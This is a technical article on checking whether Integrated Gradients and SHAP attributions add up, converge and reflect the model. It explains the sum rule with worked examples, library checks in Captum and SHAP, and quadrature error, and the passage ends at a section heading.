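# Checking whether feature attributions add up, converge and reflect the model: Integrated Gradients and SHAP

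## What does it mean for attributions to add up to a prediction?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine learning model. If the model takes in features such as the income, age and debts on a loan application and produces a number, an attribution method assigns each feature a positive or negative share of that number. Engineers use these shares to debug models and to look for features a model shouldn't rely on, and a bank might use them to tell an applicant why it rejected her. Two of the best-known methods were published in 2017. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which calculates the shares from the slopes of a neural network's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory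 for dividing payoffs.

For both methods, a theorem guarantees that the attributions add up to the prediction minus a reference value. The theorem applies to exact quantities, an integral for Integrated Gradients and an average over a very large number of feature orderings for SHAP. Software usually approximates these quantities, so the attributions can add up to the wrong total or, worse, add up to the right total even though the individual values are wrong.

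### What gets divided, and compared with what

An attribution method divides a single number among the input's features. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories has a thousand outputs, so anyone who wants an explanation has to choose one, such as the probability of "fireboat" or its logit, which is the raw value the network computes before it turns its outputs into probabilities. For a model that prices houses, the number is the predicted price. We call this number the model score and write it as F(x), where x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the input.

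A linear model's prediction is easy to divide among its features. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. If the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. The coefficients would rank the two the other way round, since a dollar in the second investment returns almost ten times as much. They are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, whereas the attributions that Integrated Gradients and SHAP produce describe how the dollars already invested led to the total.

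Crediting the first investment with $105,000 compares the prediction with the one the model would make if nobody had invested anything. The input with no investments is the baseline, written x′, and it represents the absence of the features. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by noting that when people blame a cause, they ordinarily have in mind how things would have gone without it. For image networks they use a black image, and for text networks they use a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that the user choose a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" On DNA sequences, they got sensible results from a reference that held the expected frequency of each of the four letters, and also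 from averaging over several shuffled copies of the sequence.

When no single input represents absence well, SHAP's standard approach is to average over a set of reference inputs, called background data, that the user supplies. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives two options for the reference value, either the model's score at one auxiliary input or its average output. With the second option, the attributions for a model that predicts salaries add up to the difference between a person's predicted salary and the average predicted salary.

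Attributions a₁, …, aₙ have the property of completeness when

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′),

with the average score over the background data in place of F(x′) where a method uses background data. Different literatures have different names for this. Sundararajan and colleagues say completeness, Lundberg and Lee say local accuracy, and game theorists say efficiency. Economists who study how to split the cost of a joint project say budget balance, as Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, point out. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, describe the equation as the nearest thing the field has to a universal target.

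### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of F is a list of slopes, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the score changes when only that feature changes slightly. The gradient at the input can miss a feature's importance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the change in x raises the score by 1, but the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient gives x no importance.

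Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average slope of the score with respect to feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the distance that feature i covers. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the score.

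The sum rule follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write g(α) for the score at the point a fraction α of the way along the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the rate at which g changes is the sum of every feature's slope times the distance that feature has to cover:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and, by definition, IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ on the right. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the same proof in three lines.

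The same argument works for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, not just a straight line. Every such path gives attributions with the same total, but the individual attributions generally differ from path to path.

The proof that the attributions add up requires the score F to be smooth enough. Sundararajan and colleagues require F to be continuous and to have slopes almost everywhere, and they note that networks built from the usual components meet this condition. Strictly, the proof needs slopes almost everywhere on the line from baseline to input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example that meets the first condition but not the second: the larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). This function has a gradient almost everywhere, but the line runs along the crease where it has none, so the integral does not exist. The problem is worse for models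 made of decision trees, whose score moves in jumps and is flat in between. If the score jumped from 0 to 1 halfway along the line, every slope outside the jump would be zero, and the attributions would total 0 instead of 1. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, therefore treat Integrated Gradients as inapplicable to tree ensembles.

### Shapley values and SHAP

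SHAP does not need gradients. It is based on a method Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among cooperating players. The method requires the payoff that every possible group of players would have earned without the others. For a model, the players are features, and the value function v(S) gives the model score when only the features in the set S count as present.

With a single baseline, v(S) is the score of a hybrid input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from x′. With background data, v(S) is the average score of such hybrids, one for each reference input. Lundberg and Lee instead define v(S) as the expected score given the values of the features in S, and use the hybrids as an approximation that assumes the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions can give different Shapley values when features are correlated. The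 sum rule below holds for any choice of v.

Given v, line the features up in some order and switch them from absent to present one at a time. Each feature gets the change in v that occurs when its turn comes. Then repeat for every possible order and average. The average is the Shapley value of the feature, φᵢ. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe it as the sequential impact of observing each feature's value, averaged over all orderings. An equivalent formula groups the orderings by which features come before feature i:

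φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S precede i in a random ordering of the features.

The proof of the sum rule is even shorter than for Integrated Gradients. Suppose there are three features and they arrive in the order 2, 3, 1. Their contributions are

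[v({2}) − v(∅)] + [v({2, 3}) − v({2})] + [v({1, 2, 3}) − v({2, 3})].

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave v(all) − v(∅), where ∅ is the set with no features. This cancellation, called telescoping, happens in every ordering, so the average over orderings has the same total.

In game theory v(∅) is zero, because a group with nobody in it earns nothing. A model with every feature absent still produces a score. *Shapley Sets* (2023) draws attention to this difference: the value of the empty set is some uninformative baseline prediction, and Shapley values divide the change from there. Lundberg and Lee write the result as local accuracy,

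F(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ,

where φ₀ is the base value, the score one would expect without knowing any of the features.

Lundberg and Lee also claimed that the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies local accuracy and two further properties. Sundararajan and Najmi dispute this. Their counterexample is the product of three features, all equal to 1, where 1 is a rare value for each. Shapley values average over all orderings of the features and give each feature a third of the credit. A single fixed ordering would give nearly all the credit to the last feature, but it would still satisfy all three properties, including the sum rule. Ruling it out takes a further requirement, that features with identical roles get identical shares.

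### A product of two features

The smallest model that shows these differences multiplies two numbers. Let F = x₁·x₂, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The score rises from 0 at the baseline to 6 at the input, so there is 6 to divide between the two features.

Gradient times input, an older method that requires less computation, multiplies each feature's value by the slope at the input. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 3, so x₁ gets 2 × 3 = 6. The slope with respect to x₂ is 2, so x₂ gets 3 × 2 = 6. The attributions sum to 12, twice the actual change in score of 6. The completeness gap is the sum of the computed attributions minus the change in score they should equal, which here is 12 − 6 = 6.

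For Integrated Gradients, the point a fraction α along the line is (2α, 3α). The slope with respect to x₁ there is 3α, which averages 1.5 over the line, so the attribution to x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope with respect to x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so the attribution to x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3. Gradient times input overshoots because it uses the slopes at the far end of the line, where each is double its average.

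Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding x₁ first leaves the score at 2 × 0 = 0, and adding x₂ then raises it to 6. In the other order, x₂ contributes 0 and x₁ contributes 6. Each feature's average contribution is 3.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
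| Integrated Gradients (exact) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Shapley values (exact) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The choice of background data affects both the sum of the attributions and how it is divided between the features. Suppose the background is two inputs, (0, 0) and (2, 2). The average score with both features absent is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. It is still 2 with only x₁ present, 3 with only x₂ present, and 6 with both present. Averaging over the two orderings gives attributions of 1.5 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂. They sum to 4, which equals 6 − 2, as local accuracy requires.

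Sun and Sundararajan give the example of a firm whose spending on a foreign part is the amount it buys, times the unit price, times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives attributions of 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These total 130.5, but spending rose by only 86. Exact Shapley values are about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

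Integrated Gradients would give the same three numbers. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every baseline and input exactly when the function is a sum of products in which no variable has a power above one and functions of a single variable. The methods can differ because they take different paths from baseline to input. Each ordering of the features gives a path along the edges of a box, changing one feature at a time, and the Shapley value averages over these paths. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between the two points. The methods agree on x₁·x₂ but not on (x₁ + x₂)³. For the latter, with a zero baseline and the input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi report 180 and 36 from Integrated Gradients and 170 and 46 from Shapley values. Both pairs add up to 216, so the sum gives no reason to prefer either.

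Two other methods for neural networks follow similar sum rules. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on the input and the baseline, records how each neuron's activation differs, and assigns credit for these differences to the features. Its version of completeness is called summation-to-delta. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the score itself backwards through the layers, keeping the total constant, so its attributions should sum to F(x) with no baseline score subtracted. However, the constants inside the network (its bias terms) can absorb part of that total. DeepLIFT's sum rule can fail when a network multiplies signals together, as Ancona and colleagues show with h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At the input (2, 3) with a zero baseline, the formula they analyse gives each feature 3, for a total of 6, although h rises only from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients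 gives 2.25 and 0.75, which sum to 3.

### What the sum can vouch for

Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that an attribution method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They say the property is clearly desirable when people use the score as a quantity, not just to pick the top label. Their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features. If the model sets someone's premium $400 above the reference, attributions that add up to $650 don't correctly account for the difference. An exact total matters less when a network only has to decide between "cat" and "dog".

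In later work, Sundararajan and Najmi treat completeness as part of the attribution problem itself, because the task is to apportion the entire difference. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn go further and say that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign, so that an attribution of 3 indicates that the feature contributed 3 to the change. Completeness alone can't establish this, because it is a single equation however many features there are. If only one feature differs from the baseline and the rest get zero, the equation gives that feature the whole change. But if two features differ, as in the product above, attributions of 3 and 3 satisfy the equation, and so do 6 and 0, or 100 and −94.

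It helps to ask separately whether the attributions sum to the change in score, whether the software computed each one accurately, and whether the exact attributions describe how the model behaves.

Checking the sum requires only the attributions, the score at the input and the reference value. Gradient times input fails this check on the product because its attributions sum to 12 instead of 6.

Accuracy is harder to establish because the exact values are usually unknown. Programs approximate the integral in Integrated Gradients with a finite number of steps. They approximate the average over all orderings in Shapley values with a sample, since twenty features already have more than two quintillion orderings. The resulting attributions can be wrong and still have the correct sum. For example, computing Shapley values for the product from a single ordering gives 0 and 6, which leaves a completeness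 gap of zero even though each attribution is off by 3. Lundberg and colleagues therefore describe an additional burden for users of sampled estimates, who have to check that the individual attributions have converged, meaning that more sampling no longer changes them materially.

For the product, the exact attributions are 3 and 3 by both methods. Setting only x₁ back to its baseline value of 0 lowers the score by 6, not 3. Setting back only x₂, or both features, also lowers it by 6. To predict all three results, the attributions would have to satisfy a₁ = 6, a₂ = 6 and a₁ + a₂ = 6, which is impossible. Completeness concerns only the removal of all the features together. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they examine can also predict the effect of removing every smaller group unless the model behaves linearly. Faithfulness is the degree to which attributions predict how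 the score responds when features change or disappear. It depends on the model and the choice of baseline, and is not guaranteed by an exact computation with a perfect sum.

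## How is the gap measured, and what does a failed check mean?

Adding up the attributions and comparing the total with the change in score takes one line of code, but interpreting the result is harder. The same gap can look negligible or alarming depending on what one divides it by, and sometimes the check fails because of a mistake in the comparison, even though the attributions are fine.

### Measuring the gap

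For computed attributions a₁, …, aₙ, the signed completeness gap is

δ = (a₁ + … + aₙ) − (F(x) − F(x′)),

with the average background score in place of F(x′) where needed. A positive δ means that the attributions add up to too much. The absolute gap is |δ|, and the relative gap is |δ| / |F(x) − F(x′)|. If the two scores are correct, δ is also the sum of the errors in the individual attributions, since exact attributions would leave no gap. A gap of 0.6 between two features therefore means that at least one of them is off by 0.3 or more.

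The relative gap is the easiest to read, but it can mislead. Take the product F = x₁·x₂ again, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), where the exact Integrated Gradients attributions are 3 and 3. Suppose a program averages the slopes at ten evenly spaced points on the line, the last of them at the input. It returns 3.3 and 3.3, so the gap is 0.6, or 10% of the change in score. (More steps would shrink it.)

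If the input stays the same and the baseline moves to (3, 1.99), the baseline score is 5.97. The score changes by only 0.03 between baseline and input, because x₁ falls while x₂ rises and the two effects nearly cancel. The exact attributions are −2.495 and 2.525. The same ten-step program returns about −2.546 and 2.475, each within roughly 2% of the exact value, but the relative gap is 337%. This gap is far larger than in the first calculation, even though the attributions are about five times as accurate. With a baseline of (3, 2), the score would not change and the relative gap would be undefined.

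Averaging the signed gap over many predictions can hide errors because positive and negative gaps cancel. At the input (2, −3) with a zero baseline, the program returns −3.3 for each feature and the gap is −0.6. The average of this gap and the first gap of 0.6 is zero, although all four attributions are off by 10%.

| Input | Baseline | Change in score | Signed gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
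| (2, 3) | (0, 0) | 6 | 0.6 | 10% |
| (2, −3) | (0, 0) | −6 | −0.6 | 10% |
| (2, 3) | (3, 1.99) | 0.03 | −0.101 | 337% |

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, avoid both problems by pooling. They extend Integrated Gradients to inputs that influence one another, such as genes that regulate other genes, and they report the gap over a batch of predictions as

Σ |δ⁽ⁿ⁾| / Σ |F(x⁽ⁿ⁾) − F(x′⁽ⁿ⁾)|,

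where n numbers the predictions. Forecasters call this ratio the weighted absolute percentage error. For the three calculations in the table it is 1.301 / 12.03, or about 11%, whereas the plain average of the three relative gaps is 119%.

On synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features, using 100 steps, Michiels and colleagues find a pooled gap of 0.14% to 0.20% of the change for their method and less than 0.00001% for ordinary Integrated Gradients. The gap for Integrated Gradients is only rounding error, because the model in this test is linear. Its slopes are the same everywhere on the line, so a single step would have given the exact integral.

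Pooling has its own weakness, because predictions with large changes dominate the result. Suppose 99 predictions each change the score by 10 and have no gap, and one changes it by 1 and has a gap of 5. The pooled gap is about 0.5%, even though the last explanation is off by five times the change it should explain. The largest gaps are worth checking as well as the pooled figure.

For two gene-expression datasets, where near-zero changes were more common, Michiels and colleagues report only the distribution of absolute gaps. On the data from real cells, the median gap is 0.0033 for Integrated Gradients and 0.0675 for their own method. An absolute gap has the units of the model score, so readers need to know the score's scale to judge it. A gap of 0.0675 hardly matters if a logit moves by 5, but it is most of the change if a probability moves by 0.1.

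A gap that is small by all of these measures can still be larger than the attribution of interest. Suppose a model predicts a price of $500,000 for a house, against a reference of $300,000, and the attributions total $204,000. The gap of $4,000 is 0.8% of the price and 2% of the change. The garden shed's attribution is $1,500. If the whole error is in that attribution, the exact value is −$2,500, meaning the shed lowers the predicted price. If the same $4,000 error is spread evenly over twenty features, the shed's attribution is off by only $200.

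### Where the 5% figure comes from

A common rule of thumb accepts a relative gap below 5%. The figure probably comes from the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, in which Sundararajan and colleagues reported that between 20 and 300 steps were enough in practice to approximate the integral to within 5%. They advised developers to check the sum and take more steps if it was off, but they did not derive 5% as a limit below which attributions are safe to use.

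It is hard to see how anyone could derive such a limit. Under a 5% rule, the third calculation in the table fails although its attributions are accurate to about 2%, and the house-price explanation passes even if the shed's attribution has the wrong sign. A sensible limit depends on what the attributions are for. Someone who plans to report every feature worth at least $5,000 needs a gap well below $5,000, whatever percentage that is. Even then, errors of opposite sign may be cancelling each other.

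### Captum's convergence delta

Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods for neural networks, calls the signed gap the convergence delta and returns it with the attributions on request. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for tangermeme, a Python library that analyses DNA-sequence models, gives the most detailed account of the delta in practice. It compares tangermeme's and Captum's versions of DeepLIFT/SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT attributions over several reference inputs.

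For nonlinear operations, DeepLIFT has to replace the ordinary slope with the change in the operation's output divided by the change in its input. For an operation that squares its input, with input 3 and baseline 0, this ratio is 9/3 = 3. Multiplying it by the input change of 3 gives an attribution of 9, which is the full change in output. The ordinary slope at 3 is 6, which would give 18. Software keeps a table of the operations that need this replacement. If a nonlinear layer is missing from the table, the program uses the ordinary slope and the attributions no longer add up.

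The tutorial shows this with a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. One of the network's outputs is a profile over 1,000 positions, and summarising the profile as a single score required a custom nonlinear layer. With the layer missing from the table, the absolute gaps for twenty references ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. Registering the layer reduced all twenty gaps to below one millionth.

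The faulty attributions looked plausible. They highlighted the short DNA pattern that GATA2 recognises, as the corrected ones did, but with larger values. The difference mattered more when the author inserted a weaker version of the pattern. The faulty attributions still highlighted it, although the corrected ones did not and the network's predicted profile had no clear peak there. Anyone judging the faulty attributions by eye would have concluded that the network predicted stronger binding than it did.

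tangermeme issued a warning about the large gaps. Captum produced the same faulty attributions without one, so a Captum user who doesn't request the convergence delta and read it has no protection against this error.

The delta can also raise a false alarm. For the network's other output, a total count, the two libraries gave matching attributions, but Captum's deltas ranged from −2.3 to −3.8 while tangermeme's gaps were around one ten-millionth. The author had passed Captum a function that adjusts attributions for the fact that each DNA position holds exactly one letter. Captum applies this function before computing the delta, and the adjusted attributions are not expected to satisfy the sum rule. Without the adjustment, Captum's deltas were as small as tangermeme's. The check should be run on the raw attributions for each pair of input and reference, before any averaging or post-processing.

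### SHAP's additivity check

The SHAP package runs its check by default in TreeExplainer, which computes Shapley values for ensembles of decision trees, and in DeepExplainer, which approximates them for neural networks with an extended version of DeepLIFT. According to the TreeExplainer documentation, the SHAP values plus the base value (stored as `expected_value`) should equal the model's output. If the sum differs too much from the output, the program stops with an error.

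The documentation does not give a number for "too much", and the check has changed over time. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) report that version 0.47.1, from March 2025, fixed tolerances that were too tight. Tests for software developers can be stricter than any user needs. One test, reproduced on the website of the software security company Snyk, fits ten trees to census data and requires the largest gap to be below one millionth. That is achievable for a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, but unrealistic for a predicted sales figure of 106,205 stored in single precision, the 32-bit format that much machine learning software uses, because neighbouring numbers of that size are about 0.008 apart. For users who need a definite limit, it is better to compute δ directly and choose a limit based on the scale of the score.

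TreeExplainer's check is also limited to explanations of the margin, which is the raw output before any conversion to a probability. Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, the documentation for another library built on the SHAP package, describes the same restriction. If someone asks for attributions of a probability, the lack of an error doesn't show that they add up, because the check did not run.

### When the comparison is wrong

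Many failures come from comparing the attributions with the wrong number, which is an easy mistake to make with classifiers. For a classifier built with XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles, TreeExplainer by default explains the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), while the model's `predict_proba` function returns the probability p. Suppose the base value is −2 and the SHAP values sum to 3. The log-odds are then 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Comparing 1 with 0.73 gives an apparent gap of 0.27 even if the SHAP values are exact. Converting the total to a probability before comparing avoids this error. A scikit-learn random forest needs no conversion because its output is already a probability for each class.

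Converting each attribution separately is harder. Seldon describes an approximation that multiplies every SHAP value by the slope of the conversion at the average score. In the example, that slope is about 0.105, so the converted attributions would sum to 0.31, but the probability rises by 0.61, from 0.12 to 0.73. TreeExplainer can explain the probability directly if the user supplies background data. This is usually the better choice, but the user then has to check the sum by hand.

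Mismatched data produces a less regular pattern. According to SHAP's documentation, the attributions and predictions must come from the same rows in the same order. If one table is shuffled, individual gaps can be large while their signed average is exactly zero, because the tables' totals still match. Preprocessing errors are harder to catch. Suppose a model takes standardised incomes, but the user passes raw dollars to the explainer. The explainer can correctly divide up the model's score for this wrong input and pass its own check. Only comparing that score with the prediction the model made in actual use would reveal the problem.

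A wrong base value shifts the gap by the same amount for every prediction. In the earlier example with background data (0, 0) and (2, 2), the exact attributions sum to 4 because the average background score is 2. Using the score at (0, 0), which is 0, as the base value gives an expected sum of 6 and a gap of −2. Averaging the two background inputs first also gives the wrong base value, because the score of an average input generally differs from the average score. Here the score at the average input (1, 1) is 1, so the expected sum is 5 and the gap is −1.

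The base value also depends on which background rows the software used. SHAP's documentation for DeepExplainer recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. The error in the average shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N rows. If a model's predictions have a standard deviation of 10, the average over 100 rows typically misses the average over the full training set by about 1. This difference creates a gap only if the user compares the attributions with the training-set average instead of the average over those 100 rows. Some software automatically reduces the background data further, and the SHAP package has logged a message when it does so since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026.

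### When the attributions are wrong

DeepExplainer can fail for the same reason as the GATA2 example, because it needs a rule for each operation in the network. In April 2024, SHAP's public list of bug reports, *Issues*, included one report that DeepExplainer's attributions for a TensorFlow model did not sum to the model's output, and another of a warning about an unrecognised layer called Chomp1d. Networks can also behave differently in training and in use. For instance, dropout switches off random units during training, so the same input can get a different score each time. SHAP's documentation therefore requires the network to be out of training mode when DeepExplainer runs.

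Rounding leaves a much smaller gap than a missing rule does. In tangermeme's tests on the count output, the gaps were below 0.0000002 on an ordinary processor and between 0.000005 and 0.0001 on a graphics processor, which adds numbers in a different order. Using 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones reduced the gaps to below 10⁻¹⁵ on both. The tutorial's rule of thumb is that gaps regularly above 0.01 point to an unregistered layer and gaps of 0.001 or less to rounding. Those limits suit that network's scores and would need adjusting for a model whose outputs are on a different scale, such as one that predicts house prices. Rerunning a few explanations at higher precision is a better test, because it removes most of a rounding error but doesn't shrink the gap left by a missing rule.

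Software bugs can produce gaps of any size. *SHAP Exception* (2021), a request for help posted online, describes a scikit-learn tree ensemble trained to predict weekly sales from 164 features. When the user asked TreeExplainer to explain a single row, the program stopped with an error. The SHAP values summed to 25,687,017,588,058.97, while the model's output was 106,205.58.

The average prediction was about 15,981, so the attributions should have added up to a change of about 90,000. The gap was roughly 285 million times that. To produce a gap that large, at least one of the 164 attributions must have exceeded 150 billion. This kind of ensemble predicts by averaging sales figures from its training data, so no combination of features could move its score that far. The attributions were therefore wrong, and neither a wrong base value nor ordinary rounding could explain the result.

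The user had already confirmed that the row had the right number of columns. Neither training a new model on 500 rows nor reinstalling the package helped, and the post ends without a diagnosis. The error message also included a suggestion to retry with the "interventional" option. This might have avoided the fault, but it would not have corrected the original attributions. By default, the program estimated the effect of absent features from the number of training rows that went down each branch of the trees. The interventional option uses background data instead, so it changes the value function and, in general, the exact Shapley values.

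A more recent bug shows how a check can fail while the attributions are correct. XGBoost adds a starting constant, `base_score`, to the output of its trees, and a model with several classes can have a different constant for each class. Version 0.52.0 of the SHAP package made the GPU version of TreeExplainer preserve all of these constants, which removed what SHAP's release notes call "multiclass additivity offsets". An error in a constant makes the total for that class wrong, but it moves v(S) by the same amount for every set S, so it cancels out of every difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) and leaves the Shapley values unchanged.

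The same fix corrected how the program handled missing values, which now follow the same branch of a tree as in the original model. That error is more serious, because sending a value down the wrong branch changes only some of the scores v(S), which can change the attributions. Version 0.47.1 had fixed a similar pair of errors, an integer overflow that made the additivity check fail and incorrect SHAP values for missing data in scikit-learn tree models.

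### Switching the check off

The error message in the sales example included the option of setting `check_additivity=False` if the difference was acceptable. This setting turns off the error but doesn't change the calculation, so the program would still have returned attributions in the billions. Using it is reasonable after computing the gap by hand and tracing it to rounding or a constant offset. If an unsupported layer or a software bug caused the gap, the user needs to register the layer, update the package or choose another explainer.

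Rescaling the attributions hides the gap more thoroughly. In *IG & KernelShap do not add up to prediction?*, a post on the PyTorch forum, a user reports that the attributions for a model of treatment effects did not add up to its output but could be rescaled so that they did. The first thing to check is whether the user forgot to subtract the reference value from the output. If so, rescaling would introduce an error by making correct attributions fit the wrong total.

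Rescaling doesn't repair incorrect attributions either. In the example of spending on a foreign part, the slopes at the final values gave attributions that totalled 130.5 instead of 86. Scaling them all down by the same factor gives 11.9 for the amount, 54.4 for the price and 19.8 for the exchange rate. The scaled attributions would pass any additivity check, but the exact ones are 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1.

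## Where does the numerical error in Integrated Gradients come from?

For most neural networks, nobody can solve the integral in Integrated Gradients on paper, so software measures the slope at a limited number of points on the line and averages the results. The error depends on how many points the software uses, where it puts them and how sharply the slope changes between them.

### From an integral to a weighted sum

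Write sᵢ(α) for the slope of the score with respect to feature i at a fraction α of the way along the line. Software replaces the integral of this slope with a weighted sum, so the computed attribution is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [w₁sᵢ(α₁) + w₂sᵢ(α₂) + … + wₘsᵢ(αₘ)]

The weights w₁, …, wₘ add up to 1. Each point requires one gradient calculation, which gives the slopes for all the features at once. A quadrature rule is a method for choosing the points and weights. Sundararajan and colleagues use the right-hand rule, which divides the line into m equal intervals, takes the slopes at the end of each and weights them all by 1/m.

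For the product F = x₁·x₂ with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the slope with respect to x₁ is 3α. The points 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 average ½(1 + 1/m), slightly more than the true average of ½, so the program returns 3(1 + 1/m) for x₁ instead of 3, and the same for x₂. The completeness gap is therefore 6/m, which is 0.3 (5% of the change in score) with 20 steps and 0.02 (0.33%) with 300.

As in the proof of completeness, let g(α) be the score at a fraction α along the line. Its rate of change, g′(α), is 12α for the product. The computed attributions add up to the same weighted sum applied to g′, while the exact total is the integral of g′, so the completeness gap is the error in integrating this one function. *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the right-hand rule and models with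 continuous slopes. The same algebra works for any rule that uses the same points and weights for every feature, as long as the exact attributions add up.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) treats the gap as a lower bound on the true error, because the errors of individual features can cancel when summed.

### Which rule to use

The left-hand rule uses the slopes at the start of each interval. On the product, it gives 3(1 − 1/m) for each feature, which is too low by as much as the right-hand rule is too high. The midpoint rule uses the slopes at the centre of each interval. The trapezoidal rule averages the left-hand and right-hand results, which takes m + 1 gradients because it uses both ends of the line. The midpoint and trapezoidal rules both give exactly 3 for each feature on the product, even with a single step. The slopes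 change at a constant rate along the line, so the overestimate in one half of an interval cancels the underestimate in the other.

When the slope s changes smoothly but not at a constant rate, the right-hand rule misses a small triangle in each interval. The interval has width 1/m and the slope changes across it by about s′/m, so the triangle has an area of about s′/(2m²). Adding up m triangles gives an error of roughly

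[s(1) − s(0)] / (2m).

Doubling the number of steps halves this error. With the midpoint and trapezoidal rules, the triangles cancel and the remaining error comes from the curvature of s. This error shrinks like 1/m², so doubling the steps cuts it to a quarter. The trapezoidal error is about [s′(1) − s′(0)] / (12m²), and the midpoint error is about half as large, with the opposite sign.

Gauss-Legendre quadrature uses unevenly spaced points and unequal weights so that m points integrate any polynomial up to degree 2m − 1 exactly. One point, halfway along the line, is enough for the product. For very smooth slopes that are not polynomials, the error of Gauss-Legendre quadrature shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/m.

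These rates assume a smooth slope, but the slope of a ReLU network can jump. For example, the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), now with baseline 0 and input 3, has slope 1 for the first third of the line and 0 afterwards, so the exact attribution is 3 × ⅓ = 1. The table compares it with the smooth function x⁴, with baseline 0 and input 1, whose exact attribution is also 1.

| Rule | x⁴, 10 steps | x⁴, 100 steps | ReLU, 10 steps | ReLU, 100 steps |
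|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand | 0.81 | 0.9801 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| Right-hand | 1.21 | 1.0201 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Midpoint | 0.995 | 0.99995 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Trapezoidal | 1.01 | 1.0001 | 1.05 | 1.005 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 1 | 1 | 1.057 | 0.994 |

Taking ten times as many steps makes the midpoint and trapezoidal errors a hundred times smaller on x⁴, but makes every rule's error only about ten times smaller on the ReLU function. The sampled gradients don't show where between two neighbouring points the jump happened, so the error depends on the spacing of the points, which shrinks like 1/m. The improvement is also uneven. Going from 10 to 20 steps leaves the right-hand rule's result at 0.9 and moves the midpoint rule's from 0.9 to 1.05.

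A large ReLU network has many small jumps in slope along the line instead of one big one. Swain and Singhi mention an exact method for piecewise linear networks that needs about 14,000 gradients per image for large models. The errors from so many small jumps partly cancel, and the slope can look smooth when the points are widely spaced. The midpoint rule may then be much more accurate than the right-hand rule at first, but lose its faster convergence once the steps are small enough to separate individual jumps. It needs no more gradients than the right-hand rule, so there is little reason to prefer the right-hand rule.

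### How many steps people use

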